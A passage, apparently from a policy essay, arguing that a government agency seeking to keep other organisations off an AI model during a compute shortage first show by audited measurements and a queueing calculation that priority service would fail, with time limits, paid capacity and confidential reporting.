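The measurements would have to cover how busy the machines running the model were, how long the agency's requests took, and how many tokens the newcomers expected to use. An independent auditor could collect these figures from the developer's records, since officials could not check Anthropic's assurances in April. An agency that uses the model should not make the final decision, because it would benefit from keeping others out.

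Officials would also have to show that priority service would fail. In the earlier example of a single machine, a government request with priority waits u / (1 − g) service times on average, where u is the machine's utilisation and g is the government's own load. Utilisation cannot exceed 1, so the wait cannot exceed 1 / (1 − g), however many organisations join. If the provider turned away every other customer, u would fall to g and the wait to g / (1 − g). The difference is

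1 / (1 − g) − g / (1 − g) = 1

Once the government has priority, banning all other users can therefore save it at most one service time per request. If each request takes five seconds, a session of 80 would finish at most about seven minutes sooner. If job lengths varied as widely as in the earlier example, where waits were five times as long, the saving could reach about 33 minutes.

Real machines work on many answers at once, so newcomers could also slow a government request after it had started. The rule should therefore require a trial in which the developer gives government requests priority for a week or two while the auditor measures the delay. Officials would have a case for keeping newcomers out only if the delay was still harmful.

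Any exclusion would need an end date tied to the arrival of more machines. A thirty-day exclusion, renewable once based on new measurements, would have been enough in spring 2026, when Anthropic expected the SpaceX machines soon. If the shortage lasted longer, the developer could admit the newcomers with low usage limits.

The agency should pay for reserved capacity from the day it asks for a delay, at the price other customers pay. If capacity were free, officials would have little reason to claim only what they needed. A thousand chips cost roughly $3 million a month in April, which is small beside the harm that one unrepaired flaw in a bank or hospital network could do. If the developer refused to sell, the agency could place a rated order under the Defense Production Act. In most cases the purchase alone would protect the agency, and nobody would have to wait.

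Publishing the measurements could show foreign spies how heavily the NSA uses a model. The agency could instead give them to the auditor and, if someone sued, to a judge. It could still publish the reason for the delay, the number of organisations affected and the end date. In an emergency, such as a foreign intelligence service already inside federal networks, officials could act first and produce the measurements within a week.
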